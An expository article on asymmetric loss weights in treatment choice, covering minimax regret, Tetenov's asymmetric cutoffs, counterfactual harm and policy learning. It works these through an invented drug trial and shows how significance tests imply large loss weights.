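# Asymmetric Penalties for Choices Worse than a Default

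## Defaults, harms and missed improvements

An asymmetric penalty is a way of scoring decisions in which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Losses and gains are measured from a starting point. In medicine, economics and machine learning, this is often a default, the action or policy that a doctor, an agency or a computer program would follow if they changed nothing. Examples include the standard drug for a disease and a bank's current rule for blocking suspicious payments. Researchers also call the default the baseline, the reference action or the status quo.

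A learning system, a program that adjusts its choices to data, often has good data on the default but little on some alternative. It can make a harmful choice by switching to a worse alternative, or miss an improvement by staying with the default when the alternative was better. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes the medical version, in which treatment A is standard care and treatment B is an innovation. A clinician can err by choosing B when A is better or A when B is better, and the patient is worse off either way. An asymmetric penalty gives more weight to harmful choices than to missed improvements. There is disagreement about whether harmful choices should get this extra weight, how much, and why.

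The example throughout is an invented trial. A standard drug cures 50% of patients, and doctors have used it long enough to know this figure. A new drug cured 54% of patients in a trial, with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error measures how far an estimate like this typically strays from the truth because of which patients happened to enroll. A trial with about 275 people on the new drug would give a standard error of this size. The usual 95% interval runs from about 48% to 60%, so the new drug could well be two points worse than the old one or ten points better. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews several results for this situation, in which the status quo is known and researchers must judge an innovation from a sample.

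Real cases are similar but messier. Manski discusses an early COVID-19 trial of lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 assigned to standard care alone. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, with a confidence interval from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher, and the investigators reported no observed benefit. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have read the same numbers as suggestive evidence for the drugs. His objection concerns what the numbers supported at the time, regardless of whether the drugs later proved effective. Requiring statistical significance puts the burden of proof on the new treatment, and in early 2020 no standard treatment had a record that justified favouring it in this way.

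### Policies, utilities, losses and regret

A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a case to an action. "Give the new drug to patients under 60" is a policy, and so is "always give the standard drug". Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, also allow policies that choose at random with fixed probabilities. They insist on defining harm against a reference policy, because "harm is inherently relative".

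A utility is a number for how good a result is. In the running trial example, a cure is worth 1 and anything else 0, so a drug's expected utility, its average over patients, is its cure rate. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it to reduce its average loss on past data, so the loss function is one natural place to put a penalty. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the engineers can multiply the loss on missed cases by 99 during training, or they can train with an ordinary loss and apply the 99 when they turn the model's probability into a decision. One method can lead to better decisions than the other.

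Regret is the gap between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice made. Suppose the new drug really cures 47% of patients. A hospital that adopts it has a regret of 3 points, and one that doesn't has none. If the drug really cures 54%, a hospital that adopts it has no regret, and one that doesn't has a regret of 4 points. Hospitals decide from trials, which can favor the wrong drug by chance, so statisticians average the regret over all the samples a trial might have produced. With two treatments, as Manski puts it, this average is the probability of the wrong choice times the size of the loss. When the true rate is 47% and the standard error is 3 points, the estimate is above 50% about 16% of the time. A hospital that adopts the drug whenever the estimate is above 50% would therefore have an expected regret of 0.16 × 3, or about half a point.

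### Four kinds of patient

Cure rates describe groups, but each patient has two potential outcomes, one under the standard drug and one under the new drug. Doctors see only one of them, because the patient takes only one drug. Each outcome is either a cure or not, so there are four kinds of patient. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, call treatment harmless, useful, harmful or useless depending on which kind of patient receives it. The table applies these labels to the new drug in two imaginary populations that both fit the running trial's cure rates.

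| Kind of patient | The new drug is | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured either way | harmless | 50% | 30% |
| Cured only by the new drug | useful | 4% | 24% |
| Cured only by the default | harmful | 0% | 20% |
| Cured by neither | useless | 46% | 26% |
| *Cure rate, default* | | *50%* | *50%* |
| *Cure rate, new drug* | | *54%* | *54%* |

In the first population, no patient loses a cure because of the switch. In the second, out of every 100 patients, the switch cures 24 who would have stayed ill and fails to cure 20 whom the standard drug would have cured. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of individuals who do worse under the chosen action than under the other one, which is 0% in the first population and 20% in the second. If a trial gives each patient only one drug, its cure rates will fit both columns, however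 large the trial is.

"Harmful choice" can therefore mean a choice that is worse than the default on average or one that is worse for a particular person. In the second population, the switch is better on average but harms a fifth of the patients. Scauda and colleagues take up a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms none of the women, but among the men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have lived without it. They think it uncontroversial that women should get the treatment first if it is scarce, but find it very hard to say whether to withhold it from men when there is enough for everyone. They also note that the example depends on a second, non-experimental dataset to determine the 21%, and that real data rarely determine such a number.

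Most utilities depend only on the action taken and its result. If two patients take a new drug and die, such a utility scores the deaths the same, even if one patient would have died anyway and the other would have lived on the standard drug. A counterfactual utility also depends on what other actions would have led to, so it can score the death of the patient who would have lived as worse.

### The threshold for acting

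Now leave the drugs aside for a simpler bet. Measured from the default, an alternative gains 10 with probability p and otherwise loses 10. Losses count K times as much as equal gains, and K is the loss weight. Keeping the default is worth 0, and acting is worth

10p − K × 10(1 − p).

Acting is the better choice when this is above zero, that is, when p > K(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives

p > K / (1 + K).

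With K = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so any bet more likely to win than lose is worth taking. With K = 3 it is 0.75, and with K = 10 about 0.91. Consider a bet with p = 0.7 under K = 3. It gains 7 − 3 = 4 on average, but its weighted value is 7 − 9 = −2, so someone following the rule declines it. Someone who declines many such independent bets forgoes an average of 4 on each. For a gain G and a loss L, the same reasoning gives the condition p > KL / (G + KL). With K = 3, a possible gain of 10 and a possible loss of 5, the threshold falls to 0.6.

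Medicine has had a formula like this for decades; Manski traces early versions to work by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives it as L / (L + P), where P is the profit from treating someone who has the disease and L is the loss from treating someone who does not. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) cover a general choice between acting and holding back. They divide the penalty for wrongly acting by the sum of that penalty and the penalty for wrongly failing to act. In one of their cases, a student is at risk of dropping out, and the penalty is 100 for needless tutoring and 1,000 for an unprevented dropout. The threshold is therefore 100/1,100, or 0.091, so the college should step in even at a one-in-ten risk. For the X-ray model, with its ratio of 99 to 1, the threshold falls to 1%.

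So unequal stakes often favour acting, and do not in themselves favour leaving things alone. The two numbers in these examples are the real sizes of two bad results, and hardly anyone objects to counting a bigger loss as bigger. The contested step is in the bet, where the loss and the gain are both 10 but the loss counts as 30. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell a larger loss from a more heavily weighted one, because a bet that risks 30 to win 10 with K = 1 has the same threshold, 0.75, as a bet that risks 10 to win 10 with K = 3.

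Language models often break this rule, even though it is simple. Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for the probability of an event, then gave them the same evidence with penalties attached and asked for a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had stated. The stated probabilities also changed when penalties were added, although the evidence was the same. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in three of the six models. A designer who writes K = 3 into a prompt therefore cannot assume that the model's decisions will reflect that value.

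### Four reasons for caution

Advice to stay with the default can rest on any of four grounds, and people often run them together.

The K in the formula gives a heavier weight to losses measured against the default. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people loss aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares language models with human judgement, represents loss aversion by the line G = λL, where a gain G just makes up for an equally likely loss L. Here λ plays the same role as K, and a value above 1 means that losses count for more than gains of the same size. This kind of caution applies even when every probability is known, but it depends on where the default is set, since moving the default can turn the same result from a loss into a gain.

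Aversion to spread needs no default. An investor who dislikes spread ranks options by their average return minus some multiple of the variance, a standard measure of how widely results scatter. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows how much this can differ from a concern with harm. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment to anything from zero to twenty times its size, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the multiple. With a multiple of 0.005, the variance of 10,000 gives a penalty of 50, so the clever trade scores 110 − 50 = 60 and cancelling scores 80. The assistant cancels, and Alice loses $20 of expected return, because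 the penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant penalized only for losses relative to leaving the investment unchanged never lowers her expected return.

Another ground is doubt about one's own estimates, which more data can reduce. A trial four times as large would cut the standard error from 3 points to 1.5 but leave K unchanged. One way to act on this doubt, which Opocher describes, is to score each policy by a lower confidence bound, its estimated value minus a multiple of its standard error. This rule penalizes any poorly measured policy, including a poorly measured default. Some doubt remains however much data is collected. With enough patients, we can learn the new drug's true cure rate but not the harm rate in the table, a situation statisticians call partial identification. A designer who raises K to compensate for thin data mixes two of these grounds,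 and will still have a high K when data are plentiful.

Choices that turn out worse than the default differ in whether they can be reversed. A hospital that adopts a drug and later finds it inferior can return to the old one for its next patients, but a surgeon cannot put back an organ. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows how planning software can underestimate the harm of an irreversible choice. The planner scores imagined futures with an estimate of the time needed to reach a goal. If that estimate is symmetric, so that a trip between two states counts as equally long in both directions, then falling into a trap with no exit adds at most 3H blocks of time to the score, where H is the number of blocks planned ahead. This limit holds however long the task is, so the planner may risk the trap to avoid a slow but safe route. If the estimate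 includes the true way back, the penalty for the trap is the whole episode. The default can also be irreversible, since a disease can do permanent damage while doctors wait.

### Six questions about one trial

There are six views on how a hospital should choose between a standard drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures an estimated 54%. People who count gains and losses equally ask which drug has the higher expected cure rate, given the trial and what doctors had reason to believe before it. Others put extra weight on losses against the status quo, so they ask how far above 50% the estimate must be before the hospital switches. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), for instance, multiplies the regret from a harmful adoption by K. People who count harm to individuals separately care less about the 4-point difference than about how many patients the standard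 drug would have cured and the new one will not. A regulator who wants proof first asks whether the trial has shown, at a stated level of confidence, that the new drug is no worse than the old. People who give bad outcomes more weight whatever caused them ask how the worst-off patients fare under each drug, regardless of what the other drug would have done for them. And when the choice can't be undone, the hospital must consider what it could still learn by waiting and what its patients would lose in the meantime.

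## The view that gains and losses should count equally

People who hold this view think that a patient who stays ill because the hospital kept the old drug has lost as much as one who stays ill because it switched. They conclude that the hospital should choose the drug with the higher expected cure rate. In the trial, that is the new drug, at 54% against 50%. If the new drug has side effects or costs more, the hospital should first subtract these drawbacks from its expected benefit. It would keep the old drug if it judged them as bad as losing five cures per hundred patients.

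The hospital doesn't know the new drug's true cure rate, however, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets out three ways to choose without knowing it. A Bayesian hospital gives each possible cure rate a probability and picks the drug with the higher average. If it starts with no opinion, its estimate for the new drug is the trial's 54%, so it switches. But if similar drugs have usually had cure rates about 5 percentage points below the standard drug's, give or take 3, that experience is as precise as the trial. The hospital then gives the two equal weight, averages −5 and +4 to get −0.5, and keeps the default. It does so because it expects the new drug to cure slightly fewer patients, and it still counts gains and losses equally.

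Another approach is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. If the new drug might cure nobody, maximin keeps the default whatever the trial found. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) adds that in some problems every policy has the same worst case, so maximin can't choose between them.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the third, minimax regret, in 1951. Write w(c, s) for the welfare that action c brings if the true state of the world is s. Minimax regret chooses the c that makes

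max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

as small as possible. The inner maximum is the welfare of the best action d in that state, so the bracket is the regret. The rule looks for the choice that is never very far from the best one.

### Why regret treats both errors alike

Manski values expected regret because it treats wrongly adopting a treatment and wrongly rejecting one in the same way, and accounts for the size of the loss from each error. Medical trials usually do neither. They allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless drug and a 10–20% chance of rejecting a good one, and the theory of testing doesn't justify the difference.

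Suppose the hospital in the running example adopts the drug whenever the trial's estimate is above 50%. If the true rate is 1 point from 50, on either side, the hospital chooses wrongly 37% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.37 points. If the true rate is 6 points away, it chooses wrongly only 2% of the time, and the expected regret is 0.14. Expected regret peaks at 0.5 points, when the true rate is about 2.3 points from 50. Raising the threshold would reduce the worst regret from wrongly adopting the drug but increase the worst regret from wrongly keeping the default. The maximum regret is therefore smallest when the threshold equals the default's 50% rate.

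If the hospital instead waits until the 95% interval excludes 50%, it needs an estimate of about 56%. Its worst regret from adopting a bad drug then falls from 0.5 points to about 0.01. But if the new drug really cures 55%, the hospital keeps the old one about 62% of the time, and its expected regret is 3.1 points. Using a significance test thus amounts to placing a heavy, unstated extra weight on harmful choices. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov compared the two approaches over many trial sizes and designs, and Manski reports that picking the treatment with the better trial average always came much closer to the optimum than common tests did.

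Judging a trial by regret also changes how large it needs to be. Manski describes a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with observation. Its investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov counted lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, as a loss of a fifth of a patient's welfare. They found that 488 patients, rather than the 1,939 enrolled, would have been enough to keep regret within that limit.

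Minimax regret also has weaknesses. Opocher notes that the worst case can be one that nobody would expect in practice. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples a trial might have produced, so a hospital can't use it to judge how good its decision is after seeing one particular result. Exact solutions are rare too. Guggenberger and Huang consider a trial with 300 patients on each of two drugs, where even the simplest symmetric rules number about 10 to the power 13,637. Their algorithm took 51 minutes to find a rule with a maximum regret of about 0.007, or 0.7 points, which matches the known optimum.

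### The reply to "do no harm"

Doctors learn the maxim "first, do no harm", which seems to give harms more weight than benefits. Defenders of equal weights reply that a result's utility should already reflect how bad it is. Manski discusses warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause major bleeding. Trials have usually made stroke the primary outcome and bleeding a secondary one. Manski would instead give a utility to each of the four possible results (neither, stroke only, bleeding only, both) and weight each by its probability. Once that sum includes the bleeding, adding a penalty for departing from the default would count the same injury twice.

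In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make a related point but endorse neither side. A doctor can save one life by withholding a drug from a patient it would kill, and another by giving it to a patient who would die without it. The two gains look equal. A rule that values the first more highly treats giving the drug as an act and withholding it as merely letting things happen.

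They also offer another reading of the maxim, on which a doctor harms a patient by choosing the treatment with the lower expected utility, given what is known about that patient. This reading fits a good deal of medical practice. Doctors accept one treatment as an alternative to another when trials show that it does about as well on average, even though some patients may do worse on it. A doctor who prescribes it still meets the standard of care. On this reading, a doctor who follows the symmetric rule avoids doing harm.

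Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the weighting of individual harms "dangerously misguided". They revisit Mueller and Pearl's example, in which 49% of men recover with treatment and 21% without it. Under a rule that allows treatment only if the chance of benefit (49%) is more than three times the chance of harm (21%), these men would not be treated, because 49 is less than 63. Among 1,000 such men, 210 would then recover instead of 490.

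The reasoning behind this is general. Let patient i recover with probability pᵢ if treated and qᵢ if not. The expected number of recoveries is

(sum of qᵢ over everyone) + (sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over those treated).

Treating someone raises the total if their difference is positive and lowers it if negative, so no other rule that uses the same information can do better than treating everyone whose difference is positive. If doses are scarce, they should go to the patients with the largest differences.

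The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so an opponent of this view has to deny that only the number of recoveries matters. Whether a utility can depend on outcomes that never happened is a separate question. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that it coherently can.

Dawid and Senn assume that the probabilities are essentially known, but in the running trial the hospital has only an estimate of 54%. Treating 10,000 patients doesn't average out the error in that estimate, because the same error applies to every patient. If the new drug actually cures 47%, the hospital loses about 300 cures. The errors do average out over many drugs, each with its own trial. The case for equal weights is therefore stronger for a national agency that decides on hundreds of drugs than for someone who faces one large decision.

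### Learning a policy when half the outcomes are missing

So far the choice has been one drug for everyone. A learning system usually looks for a policy that depends on the patient, and it often has only records of what doctors did. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, give a standard version of the problem. Each record holds a patient's characteristics X, the action W (1 for the new drug, 0 for the default) and the outcome Y, measured net of the treatment's cost. A policy π turns X into an action. Its value is the average outcome if everyone followed it,

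V(π) = E[Y(π(X))],

and the learner wants the policy with the highest value in some permitted class, such as short decision trees or policies that fit a budget.

Each record shows only one of the patient's two potential outcomes, and which one is missing is not random. If doctors gave the new drug mostly to healthier patients, comparing average outcomes will make the drug look better than it is. Two assumptions make it possible to correct for this. The recorded characteristics must account for every reason the two groups of patients would have fared differently even on the same drug, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of getting either drug, which statisticians call overlap. A randomized trial satisfies both assumptions by design.

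Inverse-probability weighting keeps the records in which the doctor did what the policy recommends, and divides each outcome by the probability of that action. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of getting the new drug, and got it, counts as four similar patients. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely, because a few records of unlikely actions can dominate it.

The doubly robust score reduces this problem by starting from a prediction. Let m₁ and m₀ be a model's predicted outcomes for a patient under the new drug and the default, and let e be the patient's chance of getting the new drug. The score is

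Γ = m₁ − m₀ + (Y − m₁)/e for a patient who got the new drug,

Γ = m₁ − m₀ − (Y − m₀)/(1 − e) for a patient who got the default.

*Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) explains that the first part of the score is the model's estimate of the effect, and the rest corrects that estimate using the weighted prediction error. The score is called doubly robust because its average is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

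Here are four invented patients, with health scored from 0 to 10. The new drug's price and side effects are worth 1 point.

| Patient | Age | Drug given | Chance of new drug (e) | Predicted, default / new | Actual | Score Γ | Γ minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 60 | new | 0.50 | 4 / 7 | 8 | 5 | +4 |
| B | under 60 | default | 0.50 | 4 / 7 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| C | over 60 | new | 0.25 | 6 / 6 | 7 | 4 | +3 |
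| D | over 60 | default | 0.25 | 6 / 6 | 9 | −4 | −5 |

The symmetric rule is to treat when the estimated effect exceeds the cost, which is 1 here. The average score among patients under 60 is (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so they should get the new drug. The average among those over 60 is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, so they should not. Inverse-probability weighting alone would recommend the new drug for everybody, largely because it counts patient C's outcome four times. The doubly robust score applies that weight only to C's prediction error, which is 1 point.

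The last column also shows how choosing whom to treat can become a classification problem. Athey and Wager choose the policy that maximizes the average of (2π(X) − 1)Γ, where 2π(X) − 1 is +1 for "treat" and −1 for "don't treat". This is the same as training a classifier, a program that puts cases into categories. The sign of each net score is the label the classifier should predict, and its size is the penalty for getting that label wrong. In the example, each age group has one patient labelled "treat" and one labelled "don't". The larger weight determines the choice for each group, with weights of 4 against 2 for the younger pair and 3 against 5 for the older. A wrong "treat" carries the same penalty as a wrong "don't treat" of the same size, whichever is the default.

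Athey and Wager prove that, under their assumptions, the learned policy's regret has a bound proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of records and d measures how complicated the permitted policies are. Quadrupling the number of records therefore halves the bound. The proof requires the exact best classifier, which can be hard to compute, and the guarantee doesn't cover faster approximate methods. Later work uses the same scores for different goals. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), for instance, uses them to learn policies meant to work well when future cases differ from past ones.

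### Treating only a fraction

Under a rule that switches everyone at 50%, a single patient's result can change the decision for the whole population. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, give the example of a trial with 100 successes, worth +1 each, and 99 failures, worth −1 each, against a default worth 0. The symmetric rule treats everyone, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. They propose squaring the regret before averaging it over samples. This average equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of the regret, so the criterion penalizes rules whose regret varies widely from sample to sample.

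Squaring regret also makes it worthwhile to split the population between the new drug and the default. Suppose the new drug is equally likely to be 3 points better or 3 points worse than the default. Giving it to everyone results in a regret of 0 or 3, and giving it to half results in a regret of 1.5 either way, so the average regret is 1.5 in both cases. The average squared regret, however, is 4.5 for treating everyone and 2.25 for treating half. More generally, if the drug is better by some amount with probability p and otherwise worse by the same amount, treating a fraction p of the population minimizes average squared regret.

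For an estimate that lies t standard errors above a known default, the rule that minimizes the worst-case average squared regret treats the fraction

exp(2.46t) / (1 + exp(2.46t)).

With 100 successes and 99 failures, the rule gives the new drug to 54% of patients. If one of the successes had been a failure, the share would be 46%. In the running trial t is 4/3, so the hospital would give the new drug to about 96% of patients. If the estimate had been 46% instead of 54%, the hospital would have given it to about 4%. The rule is less sensitive to sampling error but does not favour the default.

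This stability comes with higher average regret. Kitagawa and colleagues simulated a case in which the treatment's true advantage was 1, equal to the standard error. Average regret was 0.16 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.21 under the fractional rule, but the fractional rule reduced the chance of losing nearly the whole benefit from 16% to 1.4%. A hospital might still hesitate to give patients with the same condition different drugs when it thinks one drug is better. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead report the fraction as a measure of how strongly a trial favours the treatment.

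## The view that losses against the status quo should count more

Under the symmetric rule, the hospital switches drugs on an estimate of 50.1%. Many doctors would want a wider margin before giving up a drug they know. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012), the economist Aleksey Tetenov worked out how wide it should be for any loss weight K. He splits expected regret into Type I regret, the expected loss from adopting an innovation that is worse than the default, and Type II regret, the expected loss from rejecting one that is better.

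Each regret depends on the new drug's true cure rate, which the hospital doesn't know, so each has a worst case. The hospital multiplies the worst Type I regret by K and chooses the rule that minimizes

max { K × worst Type I regret, worst Type II regret }.

With K = 1 this is ordinary minimax regret.

### Why the solution is a single cutoff

Suppose the trial's estimate of the new drug's advantage is normally distributed around the true advantage, with a known standard error. The hospital then needs to consider only cutoff rules, which adopt the drug when the estimate is high enough. Other rules are possible, such as adopting the drug on middling estimates and refusing it on very high ones. But a better drug makes high estimates relatively more likely, so for any rule there is a cutoff rule that adopts good drugs at least as often and bad drugs no more often. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical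 Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, cites Karlin and Rubin (1956) for this result.

Measure everything in standard errors, and let the hospital adopt the drug when its estimated advantage is above T. If the drug is really worse by a, the hospital adopts it only when chance pushes the estimate up by more than a + T. This happens with probability Φ(−(a + T)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the drug is really better by a, the hospital rejects it with probability Φ(T − a). The two worst cases are

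R₁(T) = max over a of a × Φ(−(a + T)),

R₂(T) = max over a of a × Φ(T − a).

Raising T makes wrong adoptions rarer and wrong rejections more common, so R₁ falls and R₂ rises. For a very low T, K × R₁ is the larger of the two, and for a very high T it is the smaller, so they cross exactly once. Moving T up from the crossing increases R₂, and moving it down increases K × R₁. Either way the larger of the two gets worse, so the best cutoff is the T that solves

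K × R₁(T) = R₂(T).

The cutoff in percentage points is T times the standard error. The table shows it for the running trial, where the standard error is 3 points. The last column gives the one-sided significance test with the same cutoff. Someone using a one-sided 5% test, for example, adopts a drug only if its estimate is so high that a drug with no advantage would reach it at most 5% of the time. Tetenov gives the weights for the 34%, 5% and 1% tests, and the other rows come from solving the same equation.

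| K | Cutoff, in standard errors | Cure rate needed | Worst Type I regret, points | Worst Type II regret, points | Same as a one-sided test at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 51.2% | 0.28 | 0.84 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 52.6% | 0.13 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 40 | 1.33 | 54.0% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 102 | 1.64 | 54.9% | 0.025 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 280 | 1.96 | 55.9% | 0.011 | 3.1 | 2.5% |
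| 970 | 2.33 | 57.0% | 0.004 | 3.8 | 1% |

The new drug's 54% is 4/3 standard errors above the default. If the cutoff is set at 54%, Type I regret is largest when the drug really cures 48.6%. The hospital would then adopt it 3.7% of the time and lose 1.37 points, for a regret of 0.05. Type II regret is largest when the drug really cures 53.9%. The hospital would then reject it 52% of the time and forgo 3.9 points, for a regret of 2.0. That is just under 40 times the Type I regret, so the hospital adopts the drug unless its K is about 40 or more.

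A Bayesian hospital with no prior opinion about the drug reaches a similar figure with a shorter calculation. After the trial, it averages over all the advantages the drug might have. The possible gains add 4.13 points to that average and the possible losses subtract 0.13, so the hospital adopts the drug for any K below about 32. A hospital that had seen disappointing results from similar drugs would stop adopting it at a much lower K.

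### Counting cures

A cure either happens or doesn't, so the estimate is only approximately normal. Tetenov also solved this case, which statisticians call Bernoulli outcomes, exactly for any sample size. The rule is again a cutoff, now on the number of cures, and it again equalizes the two weighted worst cases. Because cures come in whole numbers, hitting equality exactly can require a lottery when the count lands on the cutoff. In large samples, as Opocher sets out, the hospital adopts the drug when

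(share cured) − p₀ > T × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the default's cure rate, n is the number of patients and T is the cutoff from the normal case.

With 275 patients and p₀ = 0.5, the hospital needs 138 cures if K is 1, 141 if K is 3 and 152 if K is 102. The running trial had 148 or 149 cures. If the default cured 90% of patients, results would vary less from patient to patient, and the same K would require a 40% smaller margin.

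The margin also shrinks as n grows. In a trial four times as large, a hospital with K = 10 needs an estimate of 51.3% instead of 52.6%. A hospital certain that the drug cured 51% of patients would adopt it at any K. In the bet described earlier, K = 3 could rule out a gamble even with known odds, because the result could still fall below the default. The hospital, however, compares average cure rates, so adoption can be a loss only if the estimate is wrong.

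### What significance tests imply about K

Customary tests, read as decision rules, put a very large weight K on harmful choices. A one-sided 5% test corresponds to K = 102, a 1% test to K = 970, and waiting until a 95% interval excludes the default to about K = 280. Tetenov thinks loss aversion could justify some tilt toward the status quo but can't easily justify this much, since K = 3 would give a 34% test. Tests also fix the chance of a Type I error first and only then reduce Type II errors as far as possible, whereas a planner who cared about both would trade one against the other.

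Textbooks give a much lower figure. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, reject the claim that tests have no basis in decision theory. Abraham Wald, who founded the theory, treated testing as a special case of it. In his version, Type I and Type II errors each have a fixed penalty, however small the harm. The worst case is a drug with almost no advantage or disadvantage. Under a 5% test, the hospital wrongly adopts such a drug 5% of the time if it is slightly worse, and wrongly rejects it 95% of the time if it is slightly better. The test is therefore the best rule when a Type I error counts 95/5 = 19 times as much as a Type II error. For a 1% test, the figure is 99.

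The increase from 19 to 102 comes from weighting each error by the harm it does. A wrong choice about a drug that is nearly equal to the default does almost no harm, so those cases hardly count. The remaining bad drugs are clearly worse than the default and seldom pass the test, while many clearly better drugs fail it.

Ignoring small improvements lowers the implied weight further. Armstrong and colleagues describe the usual way to plan an experiment, which is to choose the smallest effect worth detecting and then recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level. If missing anything smaller doesn't matter, the worst error rates are 5% and 20%, and the implied weight is only 4. So the same test can imply a weight of 4, 19 or 102, depending on which mistakes count and whether their size matters. The relevant figure for a hospital choosing a drug is 102,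 because the size of a mistake matters there, and an improvement of three points is worth having even if the trial's planners were looking for seven.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports Manski and Tetenov's finding for a trial with 145 patients on each drug. Maximum regret was 5 percentage points when using a one-sided 5% test and 1 point when picking the drug with the better average.

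Someone who defends a 5% test on the ground that losses matter more therefore has to defend a weight of about a hundred, and has to apply it to both a new painkiller and a new cancer drug. This doesn't show that K should be 1.

### Reasons for a weight above 1

The simplest reason is loss aversion. Patients may feel a fall in the cure rate more keenly than an equal rise, and a hospital that serves them might respect that. Another reason is accountability, since a doctor who switches drugs and does harm can expect more blame than one who stuck with the standard drug while patients missed a better one. *Regret and the Status Quo*, a blog post, quotes a psychology paper by Zeelenberg and colleagues on regret, the private counterpart of blame. They cite many studies in which people regretted a result more if it came from acting than from doing nothing.

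Switching also costs money and takes effort, since staff need training and pharmacies need new stock. If a new drug turns out worse, patients may lose trust and refuse the next one even if it is good.

People who favour equal weights reply, as they do about side effects, that the hospital should include these costs in the outcomes and leave K at 1. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) subtracts the cost of treatment before applying symmetric minimax regret. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) does the same with the cost of implementing a policy, and adds the option of paying for more data.

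The reply seems right about switching costs, and it makes a practical difference. Suppose two hospitals both require the new drug to reach 52% in the running trial. One has K = 6, and the other has K = 1 but considers switching as bad as losing two cures per hundred patients. After a trial four times as large, the hospital with K = 6 would accept 51%, while the other would still require 52%, because retraining costs the same however much anyone knows about the drug. A hospital that uses K to represent switching costs will therefore be too lenient once it has good data.

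Trust is harder to separate from K. If each point of harm to patients also causes two points of damage through lost trust, and missed improvements cause no such damage, then counting the lost trust gives K = 3. K then summarizes real consequences, which researchers could try to measure. For K to reach 102, the damage to trust would have to be about a hundred times the direct harm.

Accountability can also be counted among the consequences, but the doctor bears the blame for a bad outcome, while patients bear the harm from the doctor's caution. A hospital that raises K for this reason gives up cures to protect its staff, and it might do better to change how it assigns blame. Loss aversion is then the only reason the reply doesn't answer at all. Someone who thinks a lost cure is worse than a missed one, even after counting every further consequence, has a view about values that no accounting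 will settle. At the modest weights that usually go with this view, the hospital would still adopt the new drug.

### Strict tests as a deterrent

There is also an argument for strict tests that needs no extra weight on patients' losses. Tetenov imagines a regulator facing companies that know more about their drugs than it does. A company with a worthless drug might still run a trial and hope for a lucky result. If the trial costs c, approval is worth b to the company and a worthless drug passes with probability α, the gamble pays only when α × b is greater than c. By setting the level of the test at

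α = c / b,

the regulator makes it unprofitable to test drugs that are worse than the default, while companies with better ones still gain from a trial. The asymmetry comes from the supply of proposals, because bad ideas are cheap and plentiful.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts this level at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. The figure is based on average trial costs of $119.2 million and a benefit of $802 million from approval, according to Tetenov's 2017 lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level falls to 2.7%. A drug with no advantage would match the running trial's result about 9% of the time, so the new drug would pass at the 15% level but fail at the 2.7% level.

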